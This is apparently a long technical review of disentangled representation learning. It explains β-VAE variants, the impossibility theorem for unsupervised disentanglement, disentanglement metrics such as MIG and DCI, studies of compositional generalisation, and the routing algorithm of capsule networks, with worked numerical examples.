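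Both groups reported that their methods achieved more disentanglement than β-VAE for the same loss in model quality. Chen and colleagues also removed the penalty on mutual information, which made no significant difference. This supports their view that the total correlation is the important term.

Independence is not enough, though. Kim and Mnih note that a code of pure noise has zero total correlation. A code can also keep all the information about the image, have independent units and still mix the factors. In the four-picture world, let the first unit be colour, as in code A, and let the second be colour times shape:

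| Picture | Code A | Alternative code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The two codes contain the same four lists, each equally common, so they have the same distribution and therefore the same total correlation. But the alternative code has no unit for shape, and a linear probe cannot recover shape from it. All 24 ways of assigning the four lists to the four pictures have zero total correlation, but only eight are disentangled.

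### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that the same problem arises for continuous factors. Two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways such that every new variable depends on every old one, but the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

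The simplest case has two factors, say size s and brightness b, with independent standard normal distributions. Define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

Both new variables have variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of s minus half the variance of b, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v have the same joint distribution as s and b. Geometrically, the distribution is a round cloud, and turning it by 45 degrees and reflecting it leaves it unchanged.

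Suppose a decoder draws images from s and b. A second decoder can take u and v, compute s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and then draw the same image. The two decoders produce every image with the same probability. A code with one unit for s and one for b is disentangled if s and b are the true factors, but it mixes the factors if u and v are. No method can determine from the images alone which pair is the true one, however many images it uses.

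One might hope to escape by choosing a prior that isn't round. If size and brightness are uniformly distributed, for example, their joint distribution is a square, and a 45-degree turn produces a diamond, which is easy to distinguish from a square. Locatello and colleagues get around this by turning a round cloud instead:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round cloud.
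3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, so that every new variable depends on every factor.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1 for each variable, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose an object is at the 50th percentile for size and the 84th for brightness, which correspond to normal values of 0 and 1. The formulas for u and v turn these into 0.71 and −0.71, which are the 76th and 24th percentiles. If we make the object larger without changing its brightness, both new percentiles rise. Yet across the dataset, the new variables are independent and uniform, as size and brightness were.

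People naturally see size and brightness as real factors and u and v as an artificial mixture. The theorem implies that this preference cannot come from the images alone. It has to come from an *inductive bias*, meaning anything that leads training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method needs a suitable bias towards some solutions, and that the dataset has to be one where those solutions match the true factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for *independent component analysis*, the problem of recovering independent signals from mixtures of them.

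### Why the units line up anyway

Higgins and colleagues found that a VAE's units often lined up with intuitive factors. If the objective were the same for every rotation of the code, the units should instead point in arbitrary directions, like those of code B. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found the reason for the alignment in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They first confirmed that rotation in general doesn't affect the evidence lower bound when the prior is round, because the decoder can undo a rotation of the encoder's output, leaving both terms unchanged. But a practical VAE adds independent noise to each unit, and after a rotation the noise in different units is usually correlated, which this kind of encoder can't produce. The title says "by accident" because Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose independent noise for convenience.

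In simplified form, their argument considers small changes around a single image, where the decoder is approximately linear. Increasing unit j slightly moves the decoded image in some direction Jⱼ in pixel space, and the length of Jⱼ is the size of the effect. Noise in the code then adds

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖Jⱼ‖²

to the squared reconstruction error. Reducing the noise would help, but the KL term charges −(β/2) log σⱼ² for each unit in use. The cheapest compromise is σⱼ² = β/(2‖Jⱼ‖²), which gives less noise to units with larger effects. Substituting this into the total cost leaves, apart from a constant,

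(β/2) Σⱼ log ‖Jⱼ‖².

Rotating the code changes the lengths of the vectors Jⱼ but not the area of the parallelogram they span (or the volume, with more than two units). For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the vectors are perpendicular. The objective therefore favours codes whose units have perpendicular effects on the image.

Suppose one factor moves the image by 30 per unit of change, another moves it by 10, and the two directions are perpendicular. With one unit per factor, the product of the squared lengths is 900 × 100 = 90,000. If we turn the code by 45 degrees, each unit has a squared length of 500, and the product is 250,000. This raises the loss by (β/2) log(25/9), or about 0.51β nats per image. If both factors moved the image by 20, the product would be 160,000 at every angle, so the loss would not depend on the angle.

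A factor therefore tends to get its own unit if its effect on the image is perpendicular to the other factors' effects and differs from them in size. This closely resembles *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, proved that a simplified VAE objective with a linear encoder and decoder gives exactly the PCA directions. They expect something similar with non-linear networks locally, around each image, but neither paper fully proves this.

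Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that it matters how much each factor changes the image. They trained a decoder to draw dSprites images from noisy versions of the true factors, and gradually raised the permitted KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, all the capacity went to horizontal and vertical position. Size came next, at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place gets so many pixels wrong. Burgess and colleagues used this result to modify β-VAE. Training starts with a low target for the KL term and raises it gradually, so that the network can learn one factor at a time.

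### Removing the convenient directions

If this explanation is right, the standard test datasets happen to suit VAEs, and a dataset with the same factors but different local variation should not. Zietlow and colleagues built such datasets. They trained β-VAE repeatedly on the original images and picked the most disentangled run and the most mixed one. Then they trained another network to compute a faint pattern from each image's true factors and add it to the image. They optimised the patterns to make the images easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder from the disentangled one. The factors and their distribution stayed the same.

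The results below are for Shapes3D, a dataset of simple computer-drawn scenes. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each factor has one unit that carries much more information about it than any other unit does. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same strength. SlowVAE and PCL also use information about how factors change over time. PCL is the only method in the table that is not a VAE.

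| Method | Original images | Faint patterns added | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The patterns lowered every VAE's score but barely changed PCL's. β-VAE lost nearly all of its advantage over an ordinary autoencoder, which has no noise in its code and scored 0.06 on the original images. Retuning the methods recovered some of the loss, but mainly in networks with too few active units to represent all the factors.

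The evidence is weaker on dSprites, where β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. Because Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to make VAEs fail, their results do not show whether ordinary photographs lack the convenient structure.

### Twelve thousand models

In early papers, Higgins and colleagues called β-VAE robust to different architectures and datasets, and Chen and colleagues called β-TCVAE fairly robust to its random starting point. Locatello and colleagues tested such claims on a much larger scale, comparing six methods: β-VAE, the version of β-VAE with gradually increasing capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between units directly. They used seven datasets, including dSprites, three variants of it with added colour or complicated backgrounds, and Shapes3D. They tried six strengths of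 the extra penalty for each method and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and other random choices. All the networks had the same architecture, with ten units in the code. They trained more than 12,000 models in total.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. These percentages depend on the range of strengths that Locatello and colleagues fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values. Still, the results make comparisons based on a few runs hard to trust.

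This variation is a problem because it is hard to train many models and pick out the good ones without labels. The scores require labels, and the quantities available without them, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, were not reliable guides. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% when the score was also different. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the figure was 80.7%.

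*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) mentions a label-free heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects models for stability across runs. It might help, but it can't rule out that all the runs settled on the same mixed code.

The study also found a gap between what the methods penalise and what researchers use. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, but the total correlation of the means generally *rose*, except in the form of DIP-VAE that penalises correlations between the means. This is possible because noise can hide a correlation. Suppose that the means of two units have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and that each unit adds independent noise with variance 0.9. The noisy values then have a correlation of only 0.09. For two normally distributed units with correlation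 r, the general formula in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives

TC = −½ log(1 − r²),

which is 0.83 nats for the means and 0.004 for the noisy values. The penalty would treat these units as almost independent, although the representation that researchers take from the network is strongly correlated.

An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same main conclusions. Neither version found that more disentangled codes reliably reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

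### Assumptions that identify the factors

Factors are *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions together determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the units. The theorem rules out identifiability for a method trained only on independent images with no further assumptions, so researchers have looked for extra information or stricter assumptions.

One kind of extra information is a label that is not itself a factor, such as the time of a recording. As Zietlow and colleagues recount, Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that such labels can make a VAE identifiable if the factors are independent for each value of the label. Suppose that two cameras took the images. With the first camera, size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1, and with the second, these variances are swapped. The covariance of the mixtures u and v is half the difference between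 the two variances, so it is 1.5 for the first camera and −1.5 for the second. If we pool the images, the covariances cancel. If we know which camera took each image, we can see that the mixtures are not independent and reject them. The label helps only if it affects the factors differently. If size and brightness had equal variances with each camera, both covariances would be zero.

Pairs of images can also provide the missing information, if we know that the two images in a pair differ in only a few factors. Changing the colour of a square changes one unit in code A, but both units in the alternative code, whose second unit is colour times shape. A method that favours codes in which few units change would therefore select code A. This assumes that the images in each pair share their other factors, and that each factor sometimes changes without the others. If every pair that differed in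 colour also differed in shape, we couldn't separate colour from shape.

Video supplies such pairs without anyone arranging them, but they help only if the factors change in a suitable way over time. SlowVAE, by Klindt and colleagues, assumes that changes between frames are *sparse*, meaning that most factors barely change and a few change a lot. If the size increases by 1 and the brightness stays the same, the change is (1, 0) in terms of s and b, and (0.71, 0.71) in terms of u and v. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so a method that assumed normally distributed changes of equal variance could not distinguish them. The sum of absolute values is 1 for s and b but 1.41 for u and v, and a method that assumes sparse changes favours the smaller sum. A scene in which everything changes steadily would violate the assumption. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), by Hyvärinen and Morioka,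 needs each factor to depend on its own past and not on the other factors. It trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring moments from randomly matched ones.

We can also restrict the decoder. If it is linear and the factors are independent and not normally distributed, independent component analysis can identify them, as Comon proved in 1994. A linear decoder excludes the alternative code in the four-picture world, because no linear map turns colour times shape back into shape. It still allows code B, but that code has a higher total correlation than code A. But most images are not linear in their factors. Moving an object sideways does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels.

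Restricting the code by choosing a different independent prior is not enough, because the theorem covers every such prior with a density. The limit on total activity in *Range, not Independence* favours separate units only when the factors' extreme values occur in every combination.

A proof of identifiability doesn't guarantee that a trained network will rely on the proof's assumption. SlowVAE has such a proof, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13 when Zietlow and colleagues added their patterns. They conclude that SlowVAE still depended more on the local structure of the images than on sparse changes over time. PCL also relies on temporal structure, but the patterns did not affect it.

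### Label-free methods since 2024

More recent label-free methods often rework components of earlier ones. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines β-VAE, FactorVAE and a gradually increasing capacity into one objective with three hyperparameters, and particular settings of these recover the older methods. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation further, into the mutual information between pairs of units and the dependence that remains between larger groups.

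Choosing the settings is still difficult. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) describes finding the best β as practically intractable and warns that a hand-designed schedule for increasing capacity can hurt disentanglement. It instead uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to control the increase.

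*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) restricts each unit to a fixed set of discrete values and again penalises total correlation. Discrete values can be a useful bias if the factors are discrete too, but they don't remove the ambiguity. In the four-picture world, all 24 codes with independent units are discrete, and 16 of them mix colour and shape.

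## How is disentanglement scored, and what does a high score predict?

The comparisons between VAEs rely on scores that measure how closely a network's units match the true factors. Computing these scores requires factor labels, which datasets like dSprites provide. Researchers commonly use several scores, which measure different properties of that match.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The score that Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE tests whether the code reveals which factor two images have in common. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, it works as follows:

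1. Choose a factor, say colour, and draw 64 pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same colour, and everything else varies at random.
2. Encode the images and, for each unit, take the absolute difference between the two images in each pair.
3. Average these differences over the 64 pairs. This gives one list of numbers, labelled "colour".
4. Repeat this for many randomly chosen factors, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the list. The score is its accuracy on new lists.

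A unit that follows only colour has an average difference of zero when the colour is fixed, so the classifier reaches 100% on code A. On code B, fixing the colour has the same effect on both units as fixing the shape, so the classifier does no better than chance. A network can also leave out one factor and still score 100%, because the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. This is how the model that Kim and Mnih found could score well without encoding rotation.

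Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score replaces the linear classifier with a majority vote. Each batch contains 64 images that share the same value of one factor, such as colour. The unit that varies least across the batch, relative to its variance over the whole dataset, gets one vote for that factor. Each unit is assigned to the factor for which it gets the most votes, and the score is how accurately these assignments predict the fixed factor.

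Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed mixed codes that do well on these scores. One has three independent factors with equal variance and these three units:

z₁ = 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.5f₃
z₂ = 0.4f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃
z₃ = 0.4f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.6f₃

Fixing f₁ removes 38% of the first unit's variance and about 24% of the variance of the other two, so the first unit varies least. Likewise, the second unit varies least when f₂ is fixed, and the third when f₃ is fixed. The FactorVAE score is a perfect 1 even though every unit mixes all three factors, because the score depends only on which unit varies least, not by how much. The β-VAE score has a similar problem. It was 0.9967 for a code in which each unit copies one of two factors at random.

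### The mutual information gap and SAP

Chen and colleagues' *mutual information gap*, or MIG, measures whether one unit holds much more information about a factor than any other unit does. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; fₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; fₖ)] / H(fₖ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the units with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor fₖ. H(fₖ) is the factor's entropy, which is the most information that any unit can hold about it, so MIG runs from 0 to 1.

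In the four-picture world, each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. The first unit of code A holds 1 bit about colour and the second holds none. The reverse is true for shape, so MIG is 1. In code B, the first unit is 2 for red circles, −2 for blue squares and 0 for the other two pictures. It identifies the colour half the time and otherwise gives no information about it, so it holds 0.5 bits about colour. The second unit also holds 0.5 bits about colour, and each unit holds 0.5 bits about shape. Both gaps are therefore zero and MIG is 0, although a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly.

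Copying the colour unit in code A gives (colour, colour, shape). Every unit still follows a single factor, but the two colour units hold equal information about colour. The gap is therefore 0 for colour and 1 for shape, so MIG is 0.5. Real networks can lose points in this way too. The two units that β-VAE used for rotation on dSprites hold about equal amounts of information about the angle, so the gap for rotation is close to zero.

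MIG does not penalise the opposite fault, in which one unit holds several factors. Suppose we number the four pictures from 0 to 3, store the number in one unit and fill a second unit with noise. The first unit holds 1 bit about colour and 1 bit about shape, and the second holds nothing about either. MIG is 1, although this code is a lookup table that stores both factors in one unit.

The *separated attribute predictability* score, or SAP, also measures a gap. It uses a simple predictor to predict each factor from each unit separately, then subtracts the second-best unit's accuracy from the best unit's. For continuous factors the predictor is a linear regression, so SAP misses non-linear relationships. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested two units that each store the fifteenth power of a different factor. Each unit determines its factor exactly, but SAP is only 0.32.

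### DCI

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in 2018. We train one predictor per factor, using all the units as inputs, and record the importance Rᵢₖ of unit i for predicting factor k. In a linear predictor, the importance could be the size of the unit's weight.

*Disentanglement* measures whether each unit matters for only one factor. We divide a unit's importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢₖ, and compute

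Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ.

This is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K of them. The overall score is an average in which more important units count for more:

D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, with ρᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ / Σᵢₖ Rᵢₖ.

*Completeness* measures whether each factor depends on only one unit. We divide the importances for one factor by their sum to get shares Qᵢₖ, and for N units compute

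Cₖ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢₖ log_N Qᵢₖ,

which we average over the factors. *Informativeness* is how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

The table below compares MIG with the first two parts of DCI on five codes for the four pictures. The DCI scores hold if the predictors are flexible enough to recover both factors and if they divide importance evenly between equally useful units.

| Code | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Factors a linear probe can read |
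|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unit per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| A with the colour unit copied | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | Both |
| Picture number in one unit, noise in the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | Colour only |
| B: code A turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| C: one unit per picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |

MIG, SAP and completeness measure whether a factor is concentrated in one unit, while disentanglement measures whether a unit encodes only one factor. None of these scores distinguishes code B from code C, although code B has a direction for each factor and code C has no parts. A low score therefore shows that the units don't match the factors, but not whether some other set of directions does. In the numbered code, the pictures are in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, so a linear probe can separate red from blue but not squares from circles.

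DCI's disentanglement score can also be misleadingly low when the units are nearly pure. In one of Sepliarskaia and colleagues' examples with 11 factors, each unit has a share of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. The score is only 0.6 because the small shares together add a lot of entropy. The score is misleadingly high in another example, where one unit follows the first factor and the second unit barely helps to predict anything. The second unit's low importance gives it little weight in the average, so the code scores 0.957 even though it has almost lost a factor. The informativeness score would show this loss, which is a good reason to report all three DCI scores.

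Sepliarskaia and colleagues conclude that MIG is the only one of the five scores that reliably does what it was designed to do. But they judge it only on whether each factor is concentrated in one unit, and the picture-number code passes that test. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) propose a replacement called JEMMIG, which also charges for anything else in the unit:

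JEMMIG(fₖ) = H(z₍₁₎, fₖ) − I(z₍₁₎; fₖ) + I(z₍₂₎; fₖ).

Lower values are better here. Both factors score 0 in code A. They score 1 in the picture-number code because the best unit for colour also carries 1 bit of information about shape.

### How far the scores agree

In their large comparison, Locatello and colleagues found that most scores ranked models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but agreed only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. The main exception was *modularity*, which measures whether each unit shares information with only one factor.

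Metrics that rank models similarly overall can still disagree widely about individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled in images decoded while changing one unit at a time. The first has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

The scores disagree partly because they estimate the relation between units and factors in different ways, using mutual information, boosted decision trees or linear classifiers. When Locatello and colleagues fed the same table of estimates into every formula, MIG, SAP and completeness agreed strongly and disentanglement agreed with them less, as their definitions would lead us to expect. Changing the table while keeping the formula often changed the ranking of the models. The scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples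 but much less so with 100, which is a problem for anyone who wants an unsupervised method because they have few labels.

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six kinds of VAE on simple rendered images of a robot arm. β-TCVAE had the highest DCI score, 0.392, but the second-lowest FactorVAE score, 0.458. The FactorVAE model had the lowest FactorVAE score. They inspected the decoded images and found that none of the six models was truly disentangled, though the one with the worst total score looked promising. They had little time for training and tuning, so the results are better evidence about the scores than about the methods.

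Researchers still use these scores. *GDLAM* (2026) reports modularity, MIG and DCI for a robot's action codes, using six dimensions of arm movement and the gripper's state as the factors. The β-VAE score may be the least useful for comparing models. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the score ranged only from 0.225 to 0.238 across architectures on Shapes3D.

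*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent test of these metrics. It built codes directly from known factors instead of training a model, so any error in a score came from the metric. It focused on DCI disentanglement, linear probes and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the correlations.

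When factors were correlated, MCC scored some mixed codes too high, and DCI disentanglement scored some too low. For example, a code might mix two factors of equal variance, s and b, as 2s + b and s + 2b. The correlation between each unit and its main factor is 0.89 if the factors are independent, but 0.99 if their own correlation is 0.9, so MCC makes the same code look almost perfectly disentangled. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes, while DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for codes that were mixed but had lost no information.

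Large codes also inflated the scores. As the number of units rose from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, DCI disentanglement for a mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80. MCC can be high even for pure noise, because with many units and few examples, some unit will correlate with each factor by chance. MCC for noise reached 0.83 with half as many units as examples, and a researcher who tests a language model layer of 4,096 units on a few hundred examples far exceeds that ratio. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code alongside the real one. Linear probes did not have this problem, but they cannot distinguish code A from code B.

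### Do disentangled codes need fewer labels?

Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would let models learn later tasks from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from each model's code, using between 10 and 10,000 examples. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably predict higher efficiency. They were associated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, but this may be because some scores also reward codes that contain more information. A code that is useless with any number of examples gets a high efficiency ratio, which is why some models with gradually increasing capacity seemed efficient.

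The clearest exception was on Shapes3D, where codes with higher MIG and DCI scores were more efficient for boosted decision trees. This makes sense because each split in such a tree uses a single unit. A tree needs one split to read colour from code A and at least two from code B, while a linear classifier can read it from either code with one weighted sum.

Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that recovering the factors is not the kind of task that should benefit most from disentanglement. They cite two other studies where the structure of the code mattered more. Disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning in one, and helped limit the influence of a sensitive attribute on predictions in the other.

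### Unseen combinations

A stronger reason to want disentangled codes is compositional generalisation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D while holding out some combinations of factor values. They used three tests of increasing difficulty:

- *Recombination to element* holds out one combination of all the factors. On dSprites they divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them.
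- *Recombination to range* holds out every image with a certain combination of two or more factors, such as all squares on the right-hand side. The network still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- *Extrapolation* holds out a range of values altogether, such as every shape on the right-hand side.

All the models passed the first test and failed the other two, whatever their DCI scores. Disentanglement affected only the kind of mistake they made. On dSprites, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones tended to draw a different shape they had seen there during training. Since the training set for the first test still contains images very similar to the test images, a model can pass by interpolating between them. Montero and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of success used tests of this kind.

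None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. It failed on the same combinations. They then tried a task that seems to demand separate factors, in which a network receives two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The networks learned highly disentangled codes but still failed on the harder tests. Lower loss is better in this table, which shows one network per test:

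| Test | Disentanglement score | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The encoder can fail as well as the decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used the same image-editing task to train networks whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95, then examined where the encoder placed unseen combinations. On dSprites, the codes for squares on the right shifted and overlapped with the codes of familiar images. The units followed the factors closely for combinations seen in training, but not for unseen ones. A high score on familiar combinations therefore doesn't show that the code is disentangled for new ones.

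Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested encoders more broadly in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained over 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including β-VAE, SlowVAE, PCL and ordinary supervised networks. The models had to predict the factors of each image. They trained on about 30% of the images, and the rest contained new combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training, or values outside that range.

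Every approach did worse on the new images, with the largest drop on photographs of real objects on a robot arm. The models mostly succeeded at combining familiar values on Shapes3D, perhaps because the floor, wall and object always appear in roughly the same places. Among the disentanglement methods, models with higher DCI scores tended to predict the factors better, with a correlation of 0.63. But the disentanglement methods as a group did worse than supervised networks that weren't specifically trained to disentangle. The correlation may arise because Schott and colleagues computed DCI using the codes of test images as well as training images, so an encoder that gave new combinations the wrong codes could score lower on both DCI and factor prediction.

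When they replaced the encoder with an oracle that gave a disentangled code for the test images too, the predictor explained at least 99% of the variance in the factors. Montero and colleagues' decoder also received a perfect code but failed, because it had a different task. The predictor only had to copy each factor's value from its own unit, while drawing a square on the right requires the decoder to have learned how shape and position jointly determine the pixels.

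*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied how a decoder can fail even when its inputs are disentangled. A convolutional network received the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a bright spot in separate units and was trained to draw the spot. No training image had a spot in a square region in the middle, but the training set included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate. For positions inside the region, the network drew several spots because it superimposed training images that shared one coordinate with the requested position. The two coordinates also became more mixed from layer to layer.

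Liang and colleagues used a modified architecture or specially chosen training images to make the network turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels, and it then generalised well from little data. The patterns can be pictured as a vertical stripe for the horizontal coordinate and a horizontal stripe for the vertical one, with the spot where they cross. In this setting, the decoder had to keep the factors separate while drawing, because separating them in the code was not enough.

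### Contrary findings

Some recent studies find that separating factors helps models handle new combinations. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a model with explicit disentanglement did better than the others on almost every pair of factors with held-out combinations. In *FlowComposer* (2026), a network must recognise new pairings of familiar attributes and objects. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered performance on every dataset, although the separation was imperfect and sometimes discarded useful information.

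These results conflict less with the failures than they seem to. The model in *Scalable Evaluation* separates the computations that predict each factor, rather than only encouraging separate units in a code that one shared network processes. *FlowComposer* tests the effect of a component for separating factors, which does not show that a higher MIG or DCI score leads to better generalisation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

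In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found that models with a separate representation for each object can generalise to new combinations of an object's properties, where standard disentangled models mostly fail.

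## Do capsule networks build the part-whole trees they were designed for?

A code with one unit per factor suits properties like size and colour, but it has no obvious way to represent a parse tree. Capsule networks were designed so that a fixed network could represent a different tree for each image. They did well on handwritten digits, but researchers who later looked for the trees mostly failed to find them.

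A *capsule* is a group of units that represents one kind of entity, such as a nose. Together, the units' activations encode whether a nose is present, its *pose* (position, size and orientation), and other properties such as colour. Capsules come in layers, with parts below and wholes above. For each image, a computation called *routing* is supposed to assign every active capsule to one parent capsule in the layer above, and these assignments form the parse tree.

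### Votes and agreement

Most later work starts from CapsNet, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. The output of each capsule is a vector. Its length is the probability that the entity is present, and its direction describes the entity. Since a probability can't exceed 1, each capsule passes its total input s through a "squashing" function:

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖).

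This keeps the direction and changes only the length. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, an input of length 1 becomes 0.5, and an input of length 10 becomes 0.99.

Each part i then predicts the output of each whole j by multiplying its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. This prediction, Wᵢⱼuᵢ, is the part's *vote*. Hinton's viewpoint argument applies here because the matrix can store how a mouth sits within a face, which doesn't depend on the viewpoint. If a mouth and a nose are in the right places relative to each other, they vote for the same face pose, and this agreement is evidence of a face.

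Routing by agreement works as follows:

1. Each part divides its output among the wholes. The shares are called *coupling coefficients*, cᵢⱼ. They add up to 1 and start out equal.
2. Each whole adds up its votes, weighted by the couplings, and squashes the sum to get its output vⱼ.
3. For each part and whole, the network takes the dot product of the vote and vⱼ, which is large when they point the same way, and adds it to a running score bᵢⱼ that starts at zero.
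4. The new couplings are cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), and the process repeats from step 2. Sabour and colleagues recommend three iterations.

Suppose two parts could each belong to either of two wholes, A and B. Both parts vote (1, 0) for A. For B, one part votes (1, 0) and the other votes (−1, 0). In the first iteration all couplings are 0.5, so the total input to A is (1, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.5, 0). The votes for B cancel, so each part's score for B stays at zero while its score for A rises by 0.5. The new coupling to A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.62.

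| Iteration | Coupling to A | Total input to A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

Both parts are now assigned mostly to A. But A was already ahead after the first iteration, when all the couplings were still equal, and the later iterations only increased its lead.

Sabour and colleagues assume that each location in the image contains at most one entity of each type. This avoids the binding problem, because all the numbers in a capsule must describe the same thing. But it also means a capsule can't represent two overlapping entities of its own type, and their test images never contain the same digit twice.

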